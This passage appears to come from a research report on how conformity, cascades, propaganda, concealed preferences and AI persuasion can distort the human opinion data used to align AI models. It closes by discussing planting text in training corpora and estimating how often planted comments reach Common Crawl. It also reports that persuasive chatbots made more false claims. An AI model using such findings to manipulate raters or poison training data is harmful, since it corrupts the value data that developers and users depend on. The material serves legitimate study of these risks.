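Both models produce datasets in which many people agree for a shared reason. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the effective sample size, the number of fully independent people who would give an equally precise average. If n raters all vary by the same amount, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, it is

effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

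The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is σ²/n for n independent ratings that each have variance σ². A correlation of ρ between ratings multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because errors in the same direction do not cancel.

For 1,000 raters with a correlation of 0.05, the effective number is 1,000/50.95, or about 20. Such a correlation is easy to overlook because, on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, two raters would agree 52.5% of the time instead of 50%. Yet it increases the margin of error on the average from about 3 percentage points to about 22. Hiring 10,000 raters instead of 1,000 barely helps, since the effective number rises only from 19.6 to 19.96 and can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here.

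Drawing raters from separate communities helps far more. If the 1,000 raters come from 20 communities of 50 people each, and the correlation of 0.05 exists only within each community, the effective number of independent raters is about 290.

A cascade is a more extreme case. If the forum settles on "no" after two votes and 998 more people follow, the thread contains the private evidence of at most two people. A member who understood this would be about 75% confident in "no" after two votes and no more confident after 1,000. Standard reward training, however, treats each comparison as a separate piece of evidence. Filters that clean web text remove duplicate documents, but a thousand comments written by different people are not duplicates.

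The formula treats the shared error as random, equally likely to fall in either direction. A campaign pushes the error in one direction, and more data can then make a developer more confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose fear lowers reported support for counting hens' suffering from 60% to 48%, as in the earlier example of the frightened raters. With 100 raters, the margin of error is about 10 points, and a careful developer would conclude that the question is open. With 10,000 raters, the margin is 1 point, and the developer would confidently conclude that most people oppose the idea.

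The ratings alone would not reveal the fear. To detect it, the developer could compare them with ratings from people the pressure did not reach, such as residents of another region.

### Questions without a right answer

The 24.7% figure is based on the assumption that one answer is correct for everybody. There is a correct answer to whether a cage injures hens, but there may not be one to how much those injuries should count against cheaper eggs. If there is not, a consensus cannot be wrong in the sense that the cascade model requires. People also have less reason to copy one another in such cases, because if the earlier voters care about different things, the next person learns little from their votes about what to choose.

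People sometimes defer to others on moral questions, though, because they think a friend or a religious leader has better judgment. The cascade model could apply in those cases, but its remedy, new evidence, might not. An inspector's report can correct a mistaken belief about cages but cannot establish how much an animal's pain matters. Cascades about values may therefore start less often than cascades about facts but last longer. Many moral disputes depend partly on facts, and new evidence can still change minds about those facts.

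Kuran's model is the better guide to purely moral questions because it applies even when there is no correct answer. It takes people's private preferences as given and defines a public consensus as false if it misrepresents them. But that test assumes that people have a private preference. A rater who has never thought about hens may have no preference to hide, and may adopt the first opinion they hear.

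## Experiments on social influence, repetition and AI persuasion

The models of false consensus assume that people give weight to what others say. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s by controlling which opinions people hear and recording how they answer. Most experiments measure only people's answers, and a value dataset also contains only answers. A few test whether people's private views changed, usually by asking them again once the source of influence has gone.

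### Agreeing out loud

Solomon Asch ran the best-known of these experiments. Students had to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line. All but one of them were secretly working for Asch, and on certain trials they gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. The 123 real participants repeated the wrong answer on 36.8% of those trials. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Bern and got 33% (*The power of social influence*, 2023). They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications, with an average of 25%.

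*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of how psychologists present Asch's conformity experiments, stresses that roughly two-thirds of the answers he collected under pressure were independent (that is, correct) and that some participants never conformed.

Asch asked participants to judge the lengths of lines, which can be measured, and nothing depended on their answers. When Franzen and Mader paid participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, errors fell from 33% to 25%. They also asked five questions about Swiss politics, which were matters of opinion, and randomly chose whether the planted group members said yes or no. After hearing the group say yes, 72% of participants agreed that trade unions should have more power, compared with 29% after hearing it say no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. This gap compares people pushed in opposite directions,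 so a group that pushes one way would move answers by perhaps half as much.

Nobody asked these students for their views again in private, so the whole gap could be public compliance. Older evidence suggests that fear of the group is only part of the explanation. In a 1955 experiment by Richard Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader describe, participants answered anonymously. Of 50 people under group pressure, 58% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of 40 people who answered alone. Some may have taken the group's answers as evidence, as in the cascade model, and others may have had no firm opinion. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, a 2018 experiment with 58 people, used a real local dispute. After a face-to-face discussion with a group that disagreed with them, 38% changed their position, compared with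 8% of those who only read opposing information. But the discussion contained arguments as well as pressure, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Paid raters usually work without an audience, but they may still be tempted to guess what others would say. In another experiment that Franzen and Mader review, a reward for accuracy halved conformity on an easy task and increased it on a hard one. This is weak evidence because the experiment had only 90 participants. If the result holds, a developer who pays raters for "correct" answers to difficult moral questions could make them rely more on the apparent majority. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a replication of Asch's experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which students conformed more to members of their own group than to outsiders, so fabricated raters might have more influence if they resemble the real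 ones.

### Votes that everyone can see

People also follow others when nobody is watching. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors in their world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero, so the eight worlds started out the same and developed separately.

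In every world, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than among visitors who chose without seeing the download counts. The most popular songs also differed from world to world. Both effects grew when the site ranked the songs by downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. Songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and those they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. A developer who observed only one world would see strong agreement but could not tell how much of it was accidental.

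In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, two of the researchers falsified the counts to invert the popularity ranking. Most songs then became as popular or unpopular as the false counts suggested, but the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted.

The closest test of a planted vote took place on a real news site similar to Reddit. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. According to the abstract of their 2013 paper, quoted in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*, artificial approval made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Other users corrected artificial disapproval, so it had no such lasting effect. On this site, at least, a campaign would have found it easier to promote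 a view than to bury one. A developer who used the site's scores as preference data would have counted both the planted votes and the real votes they attracted, and deleting the planted votes would not have removed the real ones.

Seeing how many others agree, without any arguments, can also change people's moral judgments and their confidence in them. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas, stated their confidence, and later judged the same dilemmas again. Between the two rounds, one group saw only the percentage of forum users who agreed with them, while a control group did an unrelated task. Participants who saw the percentage changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of cases,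 compared with 5.3% in the control group. They also became more confident in 25.9% of the cases where their confidence had room to rise, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

Chen and colleagues showed participants genuine tallies, but participants could not have spotted a false one. Nobody else saw their answers, so fear of disapproval is an unlikely explanation, though some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The study counts a judgment as weakened if the person lost confidence in it, even if the verdict stayed the same, so the effect is smaller than it may sound. Preference data that record only the chosen answer would miss these losses of confidence.

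### One voice that sounds like many

A campaign can sometimes make a view look popular without many fake people. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) asked 177 students to read comments from a supposed focus group of five New Jersey homeowners, all in favour of preserving open land. The students then estimated how much support the idea had.

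| Comments the students read | Estimated support in the focus group (1 to 7) | Estimated share of all homeowners in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Three, from three people | 6.22 | 72% |
| Three, from one person | 5.43 | 66% |
| One, from one person | 4.66 | 57% |

One person who made the same point three times had about half the effect of two additional supporters. The pattern was the same among the 137 students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken, so faulty memory doesn't explain it. Weaver and colleagues attribute the effect of repetition to familiarity, which makes an opinion come to mind easily and so seem widely held. In a second experiment, with 60 students, one employee who repeated a view had at least as much effect as three employees who each stated it once.

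These students were estimating other people's opinions, and repetition may not have changed their own. But in Kuran's model of hidden preferences, people use such estimates to decide whether to speak up, so one persistent person could keep people who disagree quiet by making their views seem less common than they are.

People also fail to discount reports that share one source. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) compared a true consensus, in which several reports rest on independent sources, with a false one, in which they all rest on the same source. Participants were equally confident in the conclusion either way. They apparently did not treat the reports from one source as roughly a single independent observation.

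In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (2021), Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle placed pro-Russian comments, written to look like those of ordinary readers, under news posts. The comments shifted readers' opinions and made them less certain. Advance warnings helped only if they rebutted the specific claims readers were about to see, and the protection was short-lived.

### How far a conversation with an AI moves policy views

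Unlike planted comments, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and, in the average condition, left people 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group. Reading a 200-word message written by a model moved people only about 7 points.

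The model's size mattered less than its post-training and instructions. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. A model told to use facts and evidence did 2.3 points better than one told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

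More persuasive models tended to make more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors may be a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasion, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. Even so, some people changed their minds after hearing false claims, and they might change them back if they learned the claims were false.

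*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, whom campaigns already employ. The experiments included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much text they write. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

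Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human. The egg producers in the earlier example needed to persuade 12 of the 60 raters who favoured answer A. At a rate of 48%, they would persuade about 29, and the tally would go from 60–40 to 31–69. This probably overstates what the campaign could achieve, because a small change of mind can be enough to cross the midpoint of a scale, and the debaters had picked positions they expected to be easy to argue for.

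The raters would also have to agree to the conversation. Participants in these experiments were paid, and the 2025 paper treats people's willingness to sit through long political discussions as perhaps the most important practical limit. Each conversation also presented only one side of an issue. The 2026 experiments compared human and AI persuaders in separate conversations, so no two persuaders argued over the same person. In a real dispute, an animal charity would also be talking to the raters, and it might cancel much of the egg producers' effect. These experiments don't show how much of that effect would survive such competition.

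### How much remains later

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The longer follow-up in 2026 found that much less of the effect lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues, typically ten months after the conversation. The effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

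An experiment with real money found a similar pattern. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When participants had another chance to donate four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

Persuasion that wears off in people can still have a lasting effect on a model through its training data. A rater might hear the egg producers' case in March, label answers in April, and return to their old view by December. The April labels would stay in the dataset, and a model trained on them in December would learn an opinion the rater no longer holds. The developer could look for this by asking some of the same raters the same questions again several months later, although honest changes of mind would show up too.

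Asking later also helps to distinguish conviction from politeness. Someone who agreed only to please a chatbot or the researchers has less reason to keep agreeing ten months later, so the remaining 1.9 points are fairly good evidence that some people really changed their minds. The 11 points that disappeared are harder to interpret, because they could reflect either compliance that ended or a real change of mind that wore off.

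### Whether moral views move as much

None of these teams tried the same persuader on both moral and policy questions, so any comparison is rough. The closest match to the 200-word political messages comes from Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They gave 189 people six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 after learning it would sell for $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o, either selfish or altruistic. Answers differed by about 13 points on a 100-point scale between the two kinds of advice. If both kinds had equally strong effects, each shifted answers by about 6.5 points, close to the 7 points for a written political message. It made no difference whether participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher.

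In a second experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma before and after reading the advice, and their answers moved by 18.5 points on average. That figure overstates the advice's effect, because it counts movement in any direction and the experiment had no comparison group that went without advice. Selling a laptop is also a mild test, because people seldom have a settled view about it. They may hold their views on abortion or eating meat much more firmly.

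The advice seems to work partly because people defer to it. In a third experiment by Landes and colleagues, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have weakened it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also reports that adding an argument made the advice no more persuasive. By contrast, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that AI advice with reasoning influenced moral judgments about as much as pressure from other people did, while unexplained advice influenced them less. This disagreement matters for defining capture, because a new view is more a person's own if they weighed the reasons for it than if they deferred to a chatbot.

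In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, the participants discussed each dilemma with one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules that hold regardless of the consequences, and the other argued for whatever produces the most well-being overall. Both groups moved toward their chatbot's way of thinking. Two weeks later, the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, was still 59% of its original size for rule-based thinking and 74% for thinking about consequences.

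Lyu and colleagues take this persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. They considered two weeks long enough for memories of the first answers to fade. But the participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, and someone who remembers an answer may repeat it to be consistent. The political effects also looked fairly durable after one month but had almost disappeared after ten, so a two-week follow-up provides little evidence about whether a moral view has changed for good.

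In the other, smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned, the ratings the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. For 26 people, the chatbot also tried to raise low ratings, which rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. The further changes during those two weeks were not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over time.

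Some of this movement could be chance, because the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to be less extreme the second time even without any argument. The comparison scenarios would not reveal this effect, because their ratings started near the middle. The team reports further analyses that rule out this explanation.

The participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests that many did not notice its influence. Their views on how severely to punish the acts changed less than their ratings of how immoral the acts were. The overall shift in views on punishment was slight after the conversation and gone two weeks later. The chatbot would therefore have influenced a dataset of answers about what is wrong, but would have had little effect on one about what to do to wrongdoers.

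## Field studies of what propaganda changed and what people concealed

In the persuasion experiments, a conversation lasted about nine minutes and most of its effect had faded within a year. Real propaganda can continue for years, and its audience often has nothing else to listen to. Its effects are also harder to measure, because governments choose where to broadcast and people choose what to hear. Listeners of a hateful station, for example, may have been more hateful than their neighbours before they tuned in. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something like a hill that blocks the signal or a person's birth date largely determines who receives a message.

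Most natural experiments record only what people did or said. Other studies are designed to find out what people think by letting them answer in ways they believe nobody can trace.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which hardliners had founded a year earlier, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how many people took part in the killing because of the station.

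The estimate relies on Rwanda's hills, which weaken the signal when they lie between a village and a transmitter, so neighbouring villages can have very different reception. Yanagizawa-Drott used software to predict the signal in every 90-metre square of the country, then calculated the share of each village that could receive RTLM. Because the station's founders may have put their transmitters where they expected support, he compared only villages in the same commune, a small district, and adjusted for each village's altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception come mostly from whether a hill happened to be in the way.

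Local courts later prosecuted about 509,000 people for violence during the Rwandan genocide. Prosecutions were 62–69% higher in villages with full reception of the radio station RTLM than in villages with none. Few villages had full reception, so RTLM accounts for a smaller share of the total, about 51,000 people or 10%. Reception of Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were less extreme, made no detectable difference. RTLM added about 6,000 militia members in villages that could hear it. Militia violence also spread beyond the station's range, with reception in villages up to 10 kilometres away adding another 16,000 members.

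The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio had such power. His *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* draws on a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators. About 85% of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. Most of the killing also took place before the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts.

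These findings conflict with the 10% estimate less than they seem to. About 15% of the perpetrators said radio had led them to attack, and a man recruited by a neighbour may not have known that the neighbour had been listening. Straus also concludes that radio had a marginal but real effect. The two accounts differ more seriously on the station's range. At the trial of RTLM's founders, a technician testified that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott's technical data list the transmitter at 1,000 watts, and the map of reception depends on that figure.

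Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that radio reception is a poor measure of listening. Rwandans listened in bars, at work and in other people's houses. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told people what he had heard. Danning also found that knowing a village's reception did not improve predictions of how many people its court would prosecute. Another researcher's reanalysis, which compared whole communes, found no significant link between RTLM and the level of killing.

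Neither result settles the matter, and the 10% figure remains plausible but not robust. A cause that accounts for a tenth of the violence may add little to a prediction when villages differ in many other ways. An analysis of whole communes also discards the differences that hills create between neighbouring villages.

Even if it is right, it doesn't show that RTLM changed anyone's values. The broadcasts also let Hutus know that the government would not punish killers, and that anyone who refused to join in might count as an enemy. A listener could act on that information out of greed or fear without hating Tutsis any more than before.

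### Radio and schools in Nazi Germany

Under the Weimar Republic, the German government controlled political news on the radio and used it against the Nazis. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his government used the same transmitters to promote them during the election campaign. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals. Before 1933, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could receive radio. The pro-Nazi broadcasts reversed this effect by the election of March 1933.

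Transmitters tended to stand near cities, where people voted differently anyway, but fixed differences between towns cannot easily explain a reversal within five weeks. Danning notes that the team also used local subscription rates to check that a stronger signal meant more listeners. This check avoided the main objection to the Rwandan study.

Once the Nazis were in power, radio's effect depended on what listeners already believed. It increased denunciations of Jews to the authorities in places with a history of antisemitism and reduced them in places with little such history.

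Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, found traces of Nazi indoctrination half a century later in surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 respondents of German descent. They classed respondents as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions about Jews. Among people born outside the 1930s, 3.6% met this definition. People born in the 1930s, who spent much of their childhood under Nazi rule, were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it. Among people born before 1950, the gap was 3.9 points. Old age alone doesn't explain the gap, since the share was also lower among people born before 1930.

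The increase was largest where antisemitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912. Local variation in radio subscriptions, cinema seats and Nazi party membership made no difference. Voigtländer and Voth therefore attribute most of the increase to schools and the Hitler Youth. They infer this by elimination, because every town had Nazi schools and so none could serve as a comparison.

Surveys also miss people who have died. Among men born in the 1920s, committed antisemites were no more common than usual. Voigtländer and Voth think many of the most fanatical had volunteered for Waffen-SS units with very high casualties. People born after 1975 never had Nazi teachers, but they were more antisemitic in towns where indoctrination had worked best. A campaign can therefore affect a value dataset through the children of the people it persuaded.

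Birth date is a less convincing source of random variation than terrain, because people born in the same years share more than their schooling. Germans born in the 1930s also shared war, defeat, and parents who had lived under Nazi rule. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2014) raise this objection to research on Nazi schooling in *Curriculum and Ideology*, and they chose a case in which they could answer it.

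### New textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school politics textbooks with the stated aim of shaping students' views. Provinces switched in different years, and only students starting high school got the new books. Researchers could therefore compare successive classes in a province that switched with the same classes in one that did not. If trust in officials rose by 8 points from one class to the next in the first province and by 3 points in the second, they would attribute the 5-point difference to the textbooks, because a nationwide change in young people's attitudes would have affected both provinces.

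Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had used the new books were more likely to regard China's political system as democratic, trusted officials more, and were more sceptical of free markets. The team estimates that the books persuaded about 20% of the students who would not otherwise have held the government's view. If 60% would have held that view anyway, the books would raise the share to 68%.

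The books were also meant to make students more willing to protect the environment and to change how students from the Han majority viewed ethnic minorities, but they did neither. These attitudes are closer to moral values than beliefs about whether China is a democracy, which is a partly factual question.

The survey measured what students said, and the college entrance exam had given them a strong reason to learn the new material. The researchers avoided wording their questions like exam questions, and the answers varied widely, which suggests that students were not all reciting. But a textbook also teaches students which opinions the authorities want to hear, so part of the effect may be that they learned a safer answer without changing their minds. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the study, describes the evidence on students' behaviour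 as mixed. Peking University admits only an elite, so the persuasion rate may be different for other teenagers.

### Campaigns that changed little

Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation close to the government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. At least 32 million US users may have seen their posts. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked the feeds of 1,496 users to surveys they answered during the campaign. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in policy views, polarisation or voting.

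In the last month of the election campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. 1% of users accounted for 70% of all exposure to the Russian posts, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of them as Democrats or independents did. The Russian campaign was trying to help the Republican candidate, whom most strong Republicans probably supported already.

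Exposure to the posts was not random, so this is weaker causal evidence than a natural experiment would give. Because 1% of the sample is about 15 people, the study provides little evidence about the effects of heavy exposure, and it covers only one platform. But it does not support the claim that the accounts changed many minds. Even a post that persuades nobody could matter for value learning, though, because it is text from a fabricated participant that a developer might collect.

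Other broadcasts have had no effect or an unintended one. Danning lists a study that found no link between access to West German television and protests in East Germany. Another found that Croatian villages with better reception of Serbian radio gave more support to extreme nationalist parties.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks such failures are normal. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he argues that people check what they hear against what they already believe and judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. His argument is partly evolutionary. If believing others had regularly harmed listeners, they would have stopped listening, and communication would have collapsed. On this view, propaganda succeeds mainly when it tells people what they already tend to think or gives them an excuse for what they already want to do.

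The German radio evidence fits this well, but the Chinese textbook evidence fits it less well, because students adopted views they would not otherwise have held. Mercier also points out that people hold many beliefs that hardly affect what they do. That is reassuring about riots and elections, but less so about value datasets, which record people's opinions whether or not they would act on them.

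### What the successful campaigns had in common

| Campaign | Competing messages | Length of exposure | Audience | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLM in Rwanda | Few for most people | About a year | Mostly adults | About 10% of participation in violence (disputed) |
| Nazi radio, early 1933 | Few on the air | Five weeks | Voters | Reversed radio's earlier effect on the Nazi vote |
| Nazi schools and youth groups | Very few | Up to 12 years | Children | Committed antisemitism two to three times as common, decades later |
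| Chinese textbooks | Many, on the internet | High school | Teenagers | About 20% of the unconvinced |
| Russian Twitter accounts | About 35 posts from news media and politicians for each Russian one | Eight months | Mostly strong Republicans | None detected |

The most consistent difference is that these campaigns had a monopoly, or something near it. Rwandan villagers had few other sources of news, and nobody could answer the Nazis on German radio after January 1933. The Chinese students could look things up online, but they could not choose another textbook or another exam. The campaigns also had government backing, so they could use rewards and threats as well as arguments.

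Five weeks of Nazi radio were enough to change votes, so long exposure does not seem necessary for that. But the only evidence of an effect that lasted for decades comes from people exposed to a campaign as children, over several years, so we can't tell whether their age or the length of exposure mattered more.

A persuasion campaign is probably most effective with people who are sympathetic but not yet committed. Nazi propaganda worked best on people who already leaned toward it and backfired on some who did not. The Russian accounts reached people who already agreed so strongly that there was little left to change.

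The egg producers in the earlier example have no monopoly and no police force, and most raters are adults. The producers therefore resemble the Russian accounts more than the Nazi government, at least if they want to change the opinions of a whole population. School visits might do more in the long run than anything they could say to adults. The comparison with the Russian accounts is weaker for a small pool of raters, because a campaign could give each rater far more attention than the average Twitter user got.

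### Measuring what people hide

Governments can also change what people say without changing what they think, as in Kuran's theory of preference falsification. In *Lying or Believing?*, Jiang and Yang (2016) studied how survey answers changed after the Chinese Communist Party purged its leader in Shanghai, Chen Liangyu, in 2006. They reasoned that the purge made it riskier for people in the city to criticise the authorities. Stated support for the authorities rose after the purge.

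Jiang and Yang found the strongest signs of falsification among people who had access to other sources of information and were also vulnerable to political punishment. These people had reason to doubt the official line but also to repeat it. Some residents may still have sincerely welcomed the removal of a corrupt official.

Researchers seldom have a purge to study, so they often use a list experiment, which lets people reveal a view without admitting to it. In the farming town where residents are afraid to say that the suffering of hens should count in farm policy, a researcher gives 500 residents four harmless statements and asks only how many they agree with, not which ones. Another 500 get the same four statements plus the one about hens. If the first group agrees with 1.90 statements on average and the second with 2.50, the difference must come from the extra statement, so about 60%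 of residents agree that hens' suffering should count. If only 48% say so when asked directly, about 12% of residents are hiding their view.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the 60% is about 12 points, as large as the gap the researcher is looking for. A direct question to the same 1,000 people has a margin of about 3 points, and a list experiment would need 16,000 people to match it. The method also doesn't protect anyone who agrees with all five statements, since a count of five reveals their answer to each one.

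### Support for Putin and for the Chinese Communist Party

Polls in Russia regularly report very high approval of President Vladimir Putin. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) ran list experiments in early 2015 and estimated his support at about 80%. That was within 10 points of the figure from direct questions, so most of the approval seemed sincere.

When the same researchers repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022, the lists put Putin's support 10 to 20 points below the polls. The method may at least partly explain this gap, rather than more Russians hiding their opposition. In placebo experiments, the team added items that nobody had any reason to lie about, and the lists underestimated those too. Researchers call this artificial deflation. People seem to undercount when a list is longer, perhaps because they pay less attention to each item.

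If residents of the farming town who are given five statements undercount the ones they agree with by an average of 0.1, the estimate falls from 60% to 50%, and almost all of the hidden support for hens disappears from the results. In the case of Putin, the same undercount would look like hidden opposition. Frye and colleagues report in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023) that they could not be definitive, but that on balance he was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

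The same problem affects a larger disagreement about how many Chinese people support the Communist Party. More than 90% of respondents say they do when researchers ask them directly. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used list experiments and found support between 50% and 70%. They regard even this as an upper limit, since some people may be too frightened to answer honestly in a list experiment too.

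*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2023) used experiments designed to correct for artificial deflation and found little sign that Chinese respondents overstated their political trust. The studies did not ask identical questions, so both could be partly right. If deflation in China were as large as the 10 to 20 points at issue in Russia, it would explain between a quarter and all of a 20-to-40-point gap. Until more list experiments include placebos, the share of Chinese citizens who hide their opposition will remain very uncertain.

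### When people misjudge their neighbours

People may also keep quiet because they are wrong about what others think. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) examined such misperceptions in Saudi Arabia, where custom at the time let husbands decide whether their wives worked outside the home. The researchers gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups from the same neighbourhood. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room agreed.

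The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. All the men could sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and 32% of those who had heard the figure did so, compared with 23% of those who had not. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. Telling the men their neighbours' actual opinions had these effects without any new arguments about women's work.

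Some of the 87% may have given the answer they thought researchers wanted, although their later choices suggest that many meant it. The sample was also young and urban. Even so, a confidential survey would have shown a developer overwhelming support for women working, while public conversation could have suggested the opposite, because men kept to the view they believed their neighbours held. A model trained on that conversation would have learned a norm that few of the speakers privately accepted, and that norm could have arisen without a campaign.

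### How often recorded opinion would mislead

The best general estimate of the gap between direct and indirect answers comes from *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), which combined three decades of list experiments. The gap is typically under 10 percentage points, and close to zero on some subjects. Researchers run list experiments mostly on topics where they suspect people of lying, so the typical gap on an ordinary question is probably smaller.

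A 10-point gap reverses the recorded majority only when opinion is fairly evenly divided. Suppose fear or embarrassment lowers reported support by 10 points on every question, and real support is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. The recorded majority would be wrong for 10% of questions, those where real support is between 50% and 60%. With a 25-point gap, it would be wrong for 25% of them. Developers should worry most about these reversals, because training can amplify even a narrow majority.

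In countries where people can speak freely, a confidential survey should therefore show roughly what people think about most moral questions. It is least reliable when people fear that the authorities will see their answers, most clearly on questions about the government itself. Public text is riskier to rely on than a survey even without a repressive government, because people who misjudge their neighbours' views may hide an opinion that most of those neighbours share. How often this happens with the moral questions people put to chatbots is unknown.

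Even a list experiment cannot reveal successful indoctrination, because people who sincerely believe what they learned at school have nothing to hide.

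## Training experiments with text planted in the corpus

A post can end up in a training corpus even if it persuades no reader. To see how such text affects a model, researchers add it to a corpus, train a model on the result, and compare that model with one trained without the added text. These experiments show cause and effect more clearly than field studies of propaganda usually can, but they don't show how much text a real campaign could get into a corpus.

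### How much planted text gets in

Reader comments are one possible route into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page of Common Crawl has about a 0.13% chance of getting through. This figure is the product of their rates for comment sections, conversion to plain text and filtering (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055), although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

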